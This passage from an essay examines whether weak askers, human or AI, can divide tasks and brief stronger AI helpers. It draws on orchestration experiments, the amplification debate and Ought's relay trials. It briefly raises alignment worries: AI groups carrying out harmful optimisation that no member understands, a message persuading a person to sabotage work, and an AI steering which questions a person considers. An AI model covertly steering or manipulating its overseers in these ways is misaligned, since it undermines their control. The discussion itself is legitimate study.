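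In *DCAS* (2026), another study of models that plan for other models, a 30-billion-parameter model did better with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (57.8 percent) than with plans from the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 (54.2 to 56.0 percent). One possible reason is that Sonnet spells out steps that Opus leaves implicit. Another is that the surrounding software suits Sonnet better.

### A weak model dividing work for a strong one

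In these experiments the planner was usually the stronger model. The councillor is in the opposite position, and a few experiments come close to it by having a small model direct a large one. (The director is the model that divides the task and hands out the pieces, whether or not it is the weaker one.)

In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system whose director never works on the task itself. At each step, the director either gives the final answer or sends a piece of the task to a helper, choosing the instruction, context, tools and model for that piece. They tested the system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that often requires web browsing and several steps of reasoning. The small director was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and the strong helper was Google's Gemini-3-Flash. For comparison, they also ran Gemini alone in ReAct, a standard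 loop in which a model reasons, uses a tool, looks at the result and repeats.

| Director | Helper | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | Gemini-3-Flash | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini-3-Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Gemini-3-Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |

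With the untrained small director, the system got 94 questions right, against 81 for Gemini alone. The 13 extra answers cost about $3.70 each. Any of several differences between the systems, besides the director itself, might explain the gain. Gemini alone gets up to 500 steps in one run. In AOrchestra, the director can send out ten helpers with 50 steps each, every helper starts afresh, and another model summarises what each one did. In OpenHands, a widely used agent program, Gemini got 109 questions right without a small director, 15 more than with the untrained Qwen3-8B and only four fewer than with the trained one.

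Comparing directors within AOrchestra is fairer. With Gemini as the helper, AOrchestra answers 38 fewer questions correctly when Qwen3-8B replaces Gemini as director. This shows that Qwen3-8B is a much worse director than Gemini, and that a strong helper doesn't make up for it. Keeping Gemini as director and replacing the helper with DeepSeek-V3.2 reduces the number of correct answers by only 20, and cuts the cost by more than four fifths. The smaller loss doesn't prove that directors matter more than helpers, because DeepSeek is nearly as good as Gemini in the ReAct loop.

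A small director may gain little from a larger helper. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter director helpers of three sizes. When the director reasoned explicitly before acting, it scored 23.0 percent on GAIA with helpers of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion. Żywot and colleagues call such systems "planner-limited". But their helpers only searched the web, ran code and read files, and a good instruction can make such jobs easy for a tiny model. When the director did not reason explicitly, the scores were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3 percent, so a larger helper partly made up for poor directions.

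Weak directors can also waste money. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten directors on 400 tasks. The directors couldn't use tools or answer by themselves, and they all had the same pool of helpers. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 points. Qwen3-30b-a3b, the smallest open director, averaged 25.2, barely more than the best helper's solo score of 24.4. It often did worse than its larger relative Qwen3.5-397b-a17b while spending more, because weak directors tend to go through more rounds and repeat work.

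The average hides large differences between tasks. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-30b-a3b scored 69 as director, while the best helper scored 32 alone. On a task that involved finding and downloading many files, it scored 22, less than half what GPT-5-mini scored alone. Most directors were worst at combining the answers. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), another test of directors, treats combining as a separate skill and notes that a director can pass on correct reports faithfully and still fail the task.

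Liu's main experiment tested the opposite arrangement, a strong model directing a weak one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a description of a software bug and decided what to investigate, while GPT-5-mini did all the work on the code. Together they fixed 62 percent of 200 bugs. Sonnet alone fixed 60 percent and used four to five times as many Sonnet tokens, which are more expensive than GPT-5-mini's. When Sonnet only reviewed GPT-5-mini's work, the pair fixed 53 percent, against 51 percent for GPT-5-mini alone, so most of the benefit came from choosing the questions and planning the repair.

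Liu also had GPT-5-mini direct another copy of itself. The pair fixed 21 of 50 bugs, and one copy working alone fixed 22. A difference of one bug isn't evidence of harm, but the pair used about five times as many tokens. The directing copy's plans looked sensible but sometimes referred to files that didn't exist, and the helper followed them anyway. *BrainAgent* (2026), which describes a system for analysing brain signals, also reported better results when a strong model directed small ones, and concluded that small models struggle more with dividing a task than with carrying out the steps.

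More computation doesn't seem to explain all the benefit of a good division. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made 4 to 16 times as many model calls per task when it directed helpers as when it worked alone. When the researchers made a single agent keep working until it had used the same number of calls, its results moved only a little closer to those of the version with helpers.

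### Teaching a small model to direct

Small models can learn to direct a helper much better. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of Gemini directing, which raised its score from 57.0 to 68.5 percent. The trained model also made 56 percent more attempts and cost almost twice as much, so it had partly learned to keep trying.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a director with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on a correct final answer, and then on low cost, speed and the user's preferences about which tools to use. They compared directors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Qwen3-8B, without this training, answered 4.7 percent correctly with only a search engine and a code interpreter, and 30.6 percent when it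 could also consult stronger models. It mostly consulted GPT-5, the strongest model available, but still scored lower than the 35.1 percent GPT-5 achieved by itself with the same basic tools.

After training, the same small model scored 37.1 percent. Across this test and another, it cost 9.2 cents per question, against 30.2 cents for GPT-5 with tools. On a test of using software functions, it called GPT-5 in only about 40 percent of its steps and still did slightly better than GPT-5 alone. This is the clearest case here of a weak asker and its helpers beating the strongest helper, though the lead in accuracy is small. With a different set of helpers, which didn't include GPT-5, the trained director fell to 22.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. It was still the best director, but a director can't supply knowledge that its helpers lack.

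Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a seven-billion-parameter director with nine commercial models as helpers. Training raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 48.1 to 77.0 percent with the same helpers, and cut the cost per question from 18 cents to 10. They also ran AOrchestra and ToolOrchestra in their own test setup, where the averages work out at about 63 and 44 percent. Their director had an advantage because it was trained for this setup, but the low scores suggest that skill at directing one set of helpers doesn't transfer fully to another.

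Uno-Orchestra saved some money by learning when not to divide a task. It can send a simple question to one cheap model and keep more elaborate divisions for tasks that need them. Cui and colleagues also hid the helpers' names from the director during training. In an earlier version of the director, revealing the names improved accuracy by less than one percentage point in each subject area but raised the cost per question from 16 to 82 cents. A director that is given the names may, like the untrained Qwen3-8B, pay for a famous helper when a cheaper one would do.

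Training has helped other small directors too. In *MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an untrained four-billion-parameter director averaged 52.7 percent on tasks involving images, slightly less than the 54.7 percent it got by answering directly. Training raised the director's average to 70.1 percent. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports that a trained seven-billion-parameter model that writes instructions for stronger models can outperform each of them.

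All these directors learned from thousands of tasks with known answers, and the councillor has no such set of transit decisions. A more realistic option is to have the AI suggest the division. In one of Ought's examples, someone has to work out how many dimes would fill a bathtub, and one of their subquestions is what a few different approaches would be. The councillor can similarly ask the AI for a list of questions whose answers would decide between the two designs, cross out the ones the council has already settled, and add one about the depot. This uses the AI's skill at dividing and the councillor's knowledge of the city, and reading the list takes only a minute or two. But it also gives the AI some influence over what the councillor thinks about, and a missing question is harder to notice than a wrong answer.

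## Tasks that resist division

A list of questions is useful only if the task can be divided into them. A helper can work out maintenance costs without knowing much about the rest of the transit decision. It is much less clear that anyone could divide the work of designing the network or inventing a new kind of mathematics. Christiano writes in *Towards formalizing universality* that amplification seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about whether they can, and the few experiments with people have not settled the question.

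### Can patience replace insight?

Christiano's optimism starts from the idea that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, puts numbers on it. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem, a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than three centuries, in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person 20 points lower needs 100 years to make the progress the cleverer person makes in one. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need

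2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

On this view, a slower thinker needs more time but no brilliant insight. However, Christiano thinks chimpanzees would never succeed, while most people above some minimum level of intelligence would.

The factor of 100 is a guess, and the argument fails if a person could never reach some insights, however long they thought. The argument also describes one person who lives for two billion years and remembers what they have learned. Amplification instead gives a huge number of people a few minutes each, so Christiano must also assume that long thought can be broken into short pieces.

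Some tasks can be divided. Someone choosing where to buy a house might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. With enough copies of themselves, they could send one to check safety in a single neighbourhood and another to check prices there. Other copies could combine these reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and more copies could use the verdicts to compare neighbourhoods two at a time until one was left. This works because a copy can judge how safe one street is without knowing the prices in another city. Zhu thinks mathematics can work in a similar way. One person lists possible approaches, others try them, and whatever difficulty remains becomes a new problem to divide.

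Christiano admits in *universality and security amplification* that some abilities don't divide. People who have learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but may not be able to explain how, so they can't pass the steps on to anyone else. He proposes to divide such tasks anyway and accept a worse translation, since no translator would see the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only suggest looking in a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts.

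He accepts this loss for safety. A long, elaborate message might contain an argument that persuades a person to sabotage the work, and he expects very simple questions to leave no room for one. An asker who just wants a good translation has no reason to accept the loss, because a helper who knows French can translate the whole sentence. Tasks that nobody can divide are therefore a much bigger problem for amplification, where the helpers start out no better than the asker, than for someone who already has a strong helper.

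### Understanding that nobody in the group has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that a crowd of short-lived thinkers can understand something that none of them understands. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains his objections, interspersed with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. The person couldn't use Chinese to order the food they like, even though Yudkowsky is willing to say that the whole room understands it. In the same way, thousands of decent people could each spend a day on a fragment of a plan that none of them understood, and their decency would have no influence on the plan. He calls such a system a "Chinese Room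 Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky also describes an agent whose copies each live for one day, starting out knowing arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. He chose this example because no everyday comparison conveys the method. Thinking of acceleration may give someone a feel for second derivatives, but not enough to design the method. The copies could blindly carry out the steps of a program that did understand calculus, but then the program would be doing the thinking.

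Christiano agrees that these are real difficulties. He says he doesn't assume that a group of well-meaning agents must itself be well-meaning, and he concedes that such agents can carry out harmful optimisation together. He thinks the danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hopes to build weak agents that avoid these kinds, then combine the agents in ways that don't introduce them. He also concedes that amplification fails if it can't gain capability without harmful optimisation.

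In response to the challenge, he suggests running a different experiment, because inventing algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time. He thought he could get a system to do things that seemed even harder to him, but he wanted to know beforehand what Yudkowsky would consider harder. He describes their disagreement as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hopes to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

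Zhu considers a similar question, which is how people who don't know calculus could build a rocket. Zhu proposes letting everyone in HCH, the endless tree of assistants, write to a shared memory. Knowledge builds up there, while the individuals behave like ants in a colony. Zhu admits to being confused about the details. Even if the proposal works, it answers only half of Yudkowsky's objection, because the group may build the rocket without any member being able to tell whether it is for exploring space or bombing a city. Zhu lists as an open problem whether people can safely divide every important task without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors".

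Unlike the ants, the councillor knows what the questions are for and reads all the answers, but this helps only if the councillor can follow them. If the case for one design depends on something that takes a year of transport planning to understand, the councillor may read a correct short answer and still not see why it matters.

### What companies show

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who has worked at several startups, thinks people already have plenty of evidence about dividing mental work, because companies try to do it every day. His *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* describes a car dealership whose sales staff don't know which cars the marketing department is advertising, so they are confused when a customer calls about one. The two groups don't sit together or talk much, and even if they did, someone would have to put the information into a form the sales staff could use.

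A lawyer and a business owner have a similar problem when they draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them together.

Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan to make AI safe by dividing the work needs every subproblem to divide, and every part of every subproblem, until the pieces are small enough. A single one that doesn't can ruin the plan. In the tree of 156 people described earlier, 31 have to divide a question. If each of them has a 95 percent chance of doing it well, independently of the others, the chance that all 31 succeed is

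0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20

Some tasks resist division, which is a serious objection to a scheme that forbids anyone to think for more than a few minutes. The objection matters less if the asker can notice which piece is hard to divide and give it whole to a strong helper.

Amplification depends on whether a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the thinking. People often point out that large companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth answers that a hundred people working for a month also put in a hundred times as many hours as one person would, and that companies often hire because they are already successful.

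Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks copies of an AI would cooperate much better than employees do. They would all be trying to do the same task, so there would be less office politics. Because every copy is the same model, developers would also have to work out only once how the copies should cooperate, while a company has to teach each employee. The groups could also be enormous, since a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents if each agent asks two subquestions. Wentworth accepts the point about working out a method once, but says bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Wentworth is surely right that size alone doesn't help, since extra agents can't fix an answer if the person at the top asked the wrong questions.

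They also disagree about how much of the trouble in companies comes from selfishness. Wentworth thinks most bureaucrats are trying to help, and found plenty of coordination problems in startups of about twenty people who shared a goal. Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical about HCH, points out that economists explain most such inefficiencies by assuming people have different interests. Without that assumption, it is puzzling that large firms exist at all.

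The members of one group house trusted each other to be honest, but early in the Covid pandemic they still spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Trust wasn't enough, because they didn't know how much their actions could harm each other. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. This removed most of the negotiating, so the effort needed to coordinate wasn't fixed.

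Wentworth and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Shah expects a coalition of Shahs to do much better than one Shah, if they have time to get used to working together. Wentworth expects the same of a small team of Wentworths, and thinks a whole society of them would be fine too, because they would form small teams, discuss things on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. But Wentworth doesn't believe in a large tree of people who each see only a fragment of the problem.

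### What makes something a subproblem

The argument is hard to settle partly because it isn't obvious what counts as dividing a task. If someone thinks about a chess position for an hour and leaves notes for the next person, have they solved a subproblem or just made some progress?

Rafael Harth, who has written about factored cognition, suggests that how easily a piece of work can be split off from a task depends on how much of its result the rest of the task needs. An hour of general thinking about a chess position produces ideas about many moves and a better feel for the game, and nobody could sum these up briefly. Working out whether to move the bishop to a particular square may be just as difficult, but the result can be as short as "the move is terrible." The player can use this without knowing any of the analysis behind it.

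Harth compares this to a program of 900,000 lines. If an amateur can write 50 lines in an hour, the program should take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred amateurs working thirty hours a week. Harth thinks this is too low by a factor of at least 20, because each line gets harder to write as the program grows. But if the program divides well, into three parts with simple connections between them, each team has to understand only its own 300,000 lines and a short description of how the other parts behave.

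This explains why the permutation task from earlier was so easy to divide. However many applications of the rule a subquestion covers, the answer is always one of 64 elements. The same point also clarifies Yudkowsky's challenge. An agent who has spent a day learning algebra can think about new things, and there may be no short message that gives this ability to the next agent.

A weakness of Harth's test is that the asker has to know which parts of the result matter. If someone shortens the answer to "the bishop move is terrible", the chess player won't learn that the move failed because of an unprotected rook, which might affect every other move as well.

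The question also has to be simpler than the one it came from, and Christiano has tried to define this. Let μ(Q) be the probability that he would come up with the question Q if someone asked him to invent questions at random, and let its complexity be

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so that a question is more complex the less likely he is to think of it. Half the time, he invents a question by first inventing a larger one and then choosing one of the N subquestions it leads to. If a subquestion Q′ could come from any of the larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

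μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

Suppose Q′ came from Q. If Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, the right-hand side is larger than μ(Q), so Q′ is simpler than Q. With 16 subquestions, 1/(2N) is 1/32, so the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its source. Roughly, someone who sees only the subquestion should have less than a one in 32 chance of guessing the larger question.

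Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition, but the idea behind it is useful. "When did this happen?" could be part of an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. "How fast do rails wear out on tight curves?" could be part of almost any question about trams. But if the councillor asks which design would cause less trouble, considering the depot, the roadworks and the voters in each neighbourhood, anyone could guess what the councillor is trying to decide, so the task has hardly been divided.

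### Solving problems in relay

In late 2018, Ought tried two ways of dividing work among people. In the first, called Relay, volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and some code, then left both for the next person. Everyone could see the original problem and could divide it however they liked or not at all.

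Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. (The final count was 103 people and 48 hours, still with four solved.) The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but we can't tell from four out of 40 by how much. The average problem got only about 70 minutes of work, and one of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so they got 40 minutes at most. Some volunteers also couldn't have solved the problems alone.

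Each player had ten minutes. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and everything people had already tried. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a well-defined job. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and the player could write this in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

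On another problem, a chain of 41 people, or almost seven hours of work, failed largely because of one wrong line of code that was still there when the last person finished. Players were mostly strangers, so they couldn't be confident that earlier code was correct, and ten minutes was too short to check it all. Other chains went better. On one problem, players built on each other's work and had the answer after three attempts. But a participant told Wentworth that people kept repeating work until somebody, supposedly usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Both may well have happened on different problems.

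The second experiment was closer to HCH. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people answered questions by splitting them into subquestions, and each person saw only the piece they were working on. Most of the questions were reading comprehension exercises from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and people usually had 90 seconds per piece. An exercise that one person could do in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought concluded that the time limit made people frantic, and that limiting how many characters they could read and write might be better. It was confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time.

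Ought called these experiments exploratory and concluded that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, which seems fair. Strangers with ten minutes each failed to solve most of the puzzles, but this is much weaker evidence against Christiano's view than success would have been for it, because the groups had little practice, the players varied a lot in skill, and nobody compared them carefully with people working alone. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that one of the puzzles would take at least fifty times as long in relay, but would have been considerably more optimistic if each player had had half an hour.

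This defence is somewhat unsatisfying because if amplification could work even though small groups of people always fail at it, experiments with small groups can never count against it. Wentworth is right that people should then take the evidence from companies more seriously. But employees can talk to each other for years, so companies aren't a very good test of short, isolated work either.

Language models make better test subjects in some ways. They can read a ten-page document in seconds, and researchers can run the same test hundreds of times. The earlier comparison of single agents with teams suggests that the answer depends heavily on the task. But every agent in that comparison used a strong model, so the results don't show whether enough weak thinkers can reach any conclusion.

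### How to recognise a task that divides badly

The councillor needs to know whether this task can be divided, not whether all thinking can, and preferably before they have spent their fifteen minutes on it.

An asker can quickly test whether a task is worth dividing by drafting briefs for two of its subquestions. If both need most of the background to the whole task, dividing it doesn't save much. If the whole transit decision takes 1,000 words to explain, five subquestions that need 100 words of background each take 500 words in total, while five that need all of it take 5,000. The asker can avoid rewriting the background by pasting it into every brief, but each helper still has to understand the entire decision to answer a fifth of it, so one helper might as well answer the whole question.

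A task can also be hard to divide because the answer to one question changes the others. An engineer who replied to Wentworth described teams of about ten people who had to explain things to each other constantly. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip might go away once somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different. The engineer thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

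The councillor can check for this by imagining a surprising answer to each question and counting how many of the other questions would need rewriting. For example, if the new trams turn out too long for the existing depot, the questions about construction costs and disruption both change. If only one question has this effect, the councillor can ask it first. If most of them do, the councillor is better off working through the problem with a single helper that remembers the earlier answers.

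Another sign that a task will resist division is that nobody can say how to test one part without finishing the rest. Project Euler shows whether a final answer is right but not which line of the program is wrong, so 41 people could work on the same faulty code. The prime-number checker was a much better piece to hand over, because anyone could try it on numbers they already knew to be prime. Ought found that it helped when players wrote tests like this for each part. The councillor can test a maintenance estimate by comparing it with what the city's existing tram lines cost. But if they ask which design fits the character of the city, two sensible people could disagree about whether the answer was any good, and no later step would show who was right.

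## Writing the question and letting the helper ask back

Asking a helper to factor a 600-digit number takes one line plus the number, although the work may need an enormous amount of computing. Someone asking whether to send a letter to an estranged sister has to write pages, because the helper needs to know what the quarrel was about, who has already apologised, and why the letter shouldn't mention the house. A cousin who already knew all this could probably answer in a minute.

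The length of a brief therefore depends on how many of the facts that decide the answer are new to the helper, and has very little to do with how hard the problem is. A strong helper already knows what a factor is, but it can't know about the house unless the brief describes it.

Harth's formal model of factored cognition leaves out the work of explaining a question. It gives each statement a number for how hard a particular person would find it to verify, but no number for how hard it is to understand. For example, most people can understand the claim that, given any finite set of primes, one can construct another prime, but far fewer could verify it. By contrast, the cousin could verify "The letter is too forgiving" at a glance, but anyone else would need an hour's explanation of what there is to forgive before they could understand it.

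### What goes into a brief

The councillor's question about maintenance falls somewhere between factoring and the letter. A usable brief for it might be:

> Estimate what each design would cost to maintain over thirty years, in today's money. Use the two attached documents and the accounts for our existing tram lines. We already own a depot with room for forty trams, and the current wage agreement runs until 2031. Leave out construction. Give a low, a middle and a high figure for each design, with the source of every number. If something you need is missing, stop and tell me.

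Only the first 14 of these 76 words are the question. The rest cover where to look, what is specific to this city, what to leave out, what the answer should look like and what to do if the helper gets stuck. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming assistant, has a similar checklist for a model that hands work to another model. The checklist includes the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the format of the answer, how success will be judged, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The handbook also warns against ever delegating "fix everything".

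It also helps to tell the helper what has already failed. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The helpers can't see the director's conversation, so the director can attach notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. The helper's reply can also leave out failures. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which studies models that search the web through a helper, found that the director may never learn that a search failed unless the helper mentions it.

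Some omissions do more harm than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) left out or blurred one part of an AI agent's instructions at a time. When the goal was unclear, agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the context was unclear, they used about 67,000 more tokens on average and were no more successful. When the constraints were unclear, they violated them more often. This suggests that an asker in a hurry should put the goal and the constraints first. A helper may be able to find missing context by using more tokens, if it is written down somewhere.

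People leave fairly predictable things out of their questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that three junior researchers put to an AI research agent over two weeks. They found 203 cases in which someone rewrote a question after seeing the answer, and in 176 of these the final version added information. Of those 176 original questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or place), 37 percent a precise technical term, and 33 percent a preference about the answer.

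Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave the altered questions to three research agents. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually made the answers noticeably worse at meeting the original need, while removing preferences mattered less. The citations were as accurate as before, so an asker who omits a detail can get a well-referenced answer to a slightly different question, and the mismatch is hard to spot. Technical terms are a particular problem for a weaker asker, since someone who doesn't know the phrase "non-aspirin NSAIDs" will ask about pain relievers.

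In a small test on 50 questions, Ruan and colleagues found that helpers did best when they received a selection from the director's history. They did worse with only an instruction, because it left out important clues, and with the entire history, because it contained a lot of irrelevant material.

### When explaining takes longer than solving

By the break-even rule, if the brief would take longer than the task, delegating can't save any time, however good the helper is.

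One reason for this is that describing the answer exactly can be most of the work. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. It isn't enough to require that each number in the output be no larger than the next, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies that. The description must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For a program this short, the exact description may be as long as the program. Similarly, a councillor who wants a motion to compensate shopkeepers for lost trade has to decide who counts as a shopkeeper, what proof they need and what happens to shops that open halfway through construction. Once the councillor has written all this down for the AI, the motion is nearly finished.

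Askers who struggle to specify what they want can often request a draft and then say what is wrong with it. It is usually easier to see that a rule is unfair to a corner bakery than to write a fair rule from scratch. The junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did something similar when they rewrote their questions, although they had to read a long report first.

Other knowledge is hard to pass on because nobody has put it into words. Some people can translate French, for example, but can't explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The writer of the letter may know at once that a sentence would anger the sister, but be unable to give the helper a rule for avoiding such sentences.

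The economist Eric von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is hard to transfer to the person who needs it in a form they can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky, and so is a huge archive or a fact that the recipient lacks the background to understand. Von Hippel argued in 1994 that people tend to solve a problem where its sticky information is, and that if there is sticky information in several places, they may divide the problem so that each part needs the sticky information from only one place. Dividing the work this way suits the letter. General guidance on how to apologise is easy to transfer, so the asker can get that from the helper and then write the letter alone.

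The asker may also be able to put all the relevant facts into words but not know which ones matter. Say the council's analyst knows 200 facts about the city's trams that might affect maintenance costs. Writing them all down at twenty seconds each would take 67 minutes, which is longer than the hour the analyst would need to do the whole calculation. A helper that understands tram maintenance could ask about the six facts it needs, and the analyst could answer in a few minutes.

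### The price of not knowing what to send

Communication complexity is the theory of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together. One of its classical results shows how much communication such questions can save. Suppose the asker has a list of K yes-or-no facts, and only the helper knows which one matters. If the asker must send a single message without hearing from the helper, how long must that message be?

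There are 2ᴷ possible lists. A message of fewer than K bits has fewer than 2ᴷ possible values, so at least two lists must produce the same message. These lists differ in at least one fact, and if the helper needs that fact, it will be wrong about one of them. To be certain of success, the asker must send K bits. Even if a small chance of error is acceptable, the message has to grow in proportion to K.

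If the helper speaks first, it can name the fact it needs by its position in the list, which takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the asker replies with one more bit. For K = 1,024, the totals are

one message: about 1,024 bits

question and reply: 10 + 1 = 11 bits

Doubling the list roughly doubles the single message but adds only one bit to the question. But the result assumes that both parties number the facts the same way and that the helper knows what to ask for. For example, a helper that doesn't think to ask whether the city owns a depot won't find out.

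Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested whether language models get this benefit. One model had a manual listing 16 or 64 error codes and whether each required service. Another knew which code the machine was showing. Together they could deliver only 64 tokens to each other and to the model that gave the final answer. When the model with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were correct. Only seven entries fit, and they included the right one in just 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were guesses. When the model that knew the code asked first, all 100 answers were correct. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the difference came from not knowing which entry to send.

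The advantage disappeared when the whole manual fitted into the message. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, sending everything also gave 100 correct answers. A limit of 64 tokens was also enough if a program packed the 64 yes-or-no entries into a compact code, which took at most 33 tokens. Most briefs don't compress this well, because few useful facts are a single yes or no.

Packing also makes a message harder to read. A manual of 1,024 entries took about 250 tokens in the compact code, but the model that received all of it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when given eight times as much room to reason. Asking first also produced 25 correct answers, with only 28 tokens delivered per case. However, the models used about 42,600 tokens altogether, mostly on reasoning, compared with 5,100 for reading the packed manual. Asking first therefore shortens the message but can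 use more computation, which suits a person with fifteen minutes and a cheap AI but may not suit an engineer who pays for both models.

The models also have to actually ask. When it was supposed to ask first, Gemma, a small Google model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when it sent what fitted without asking. It was correct in all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry got through.

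Chu and Shen also found that askers should send facts, not just conclusions. If one model knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the company delivered, each can only estimate a 50 percent chance that they match. Combining those estimates doesn't help, but comparing the two connector types shows whether they match. In a more detailed version with 60 orders, combining the models' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and passing on the specifications gave 60. Similarly, the number of trams the depot holds is more useful to the councillor's helper than "The depot is probably big enough."

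### Putting structure into words

Most briefs also have to explain how facts fit together. For example, "Take the subsidy off the fare and double it" could mean doubling the subsidy or doubling what remains.

Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, measured how much of this structure gets lost. They gave a model an arithmetic expression with two to eight operations and had it restate the expression as a short word problem without mathematical symbols. Another model then tried to recover the expression from the words alone. Sixteen models took both roles on 2,450 expressions. The best pair, GPT-5 writing and Gemini-3.1-Pro reading, got 92.9 percent right. In at least 73.6 percent of failures, none of the sixteen readers could recover the expression, so the fault was almost certainly in the writing.

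This is bad news for weaker askers, who normally do the writing. Their results include these three smaller models paired with Gemini-3.1-Pro:

| Smaller model | It writes, Gemini reads | Gemini writes, it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.6% | 70.2% |
| Phi-4 | 35.5% | 72.8% |

Even a strong reader can't recover what a weak writer has left ambiguous, so it may be worth having the helper restate the task in its own words before it starts. The asker then only has to read and correct the restatement, and a weak reader can often follow a strong writer. Suau and colleagues didn't test this, and an asker might also approve a restatement that is subtly wrong.

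Another remedy is to replace prose with a structured format such as JSON, which explicitly marks what belongs together. The larger Qwen3 models recovered 85 to 88 percent of expressions from structured formats, but only 51 to 70 percent from word problems written by the strongest models. Models with fewer than four billion parameters did no better with the structured formats, apparently because they couldn't read them fluently. The councillor could similarly use a table with one row for each design.

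Models can also learn to write more clearly. Ten open models began with writing scores between 0.1 and 26.9 percent. After training on about 3,600 examples that used the same arithmetic operations as the test, they scored between 52 and 60 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for Gemini-3.1-Pro without such training. When the training examples used unrelated operations on coloured objects, the best open model reached 32.7 percent, so the skill carried over only partly to new material.

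### Teaching a small model when and what to ask

Even when a small model has every fact in front of it, it may ask a useless question. Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, let small models consult a stronger one while they worked on mathematics and programming problems. A model could stop once per problem, send a question and continue with the reply. The helper saw only the question, and the cost of asking was

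tokens in the question + 6 × tokens in the reply

because providers charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads.

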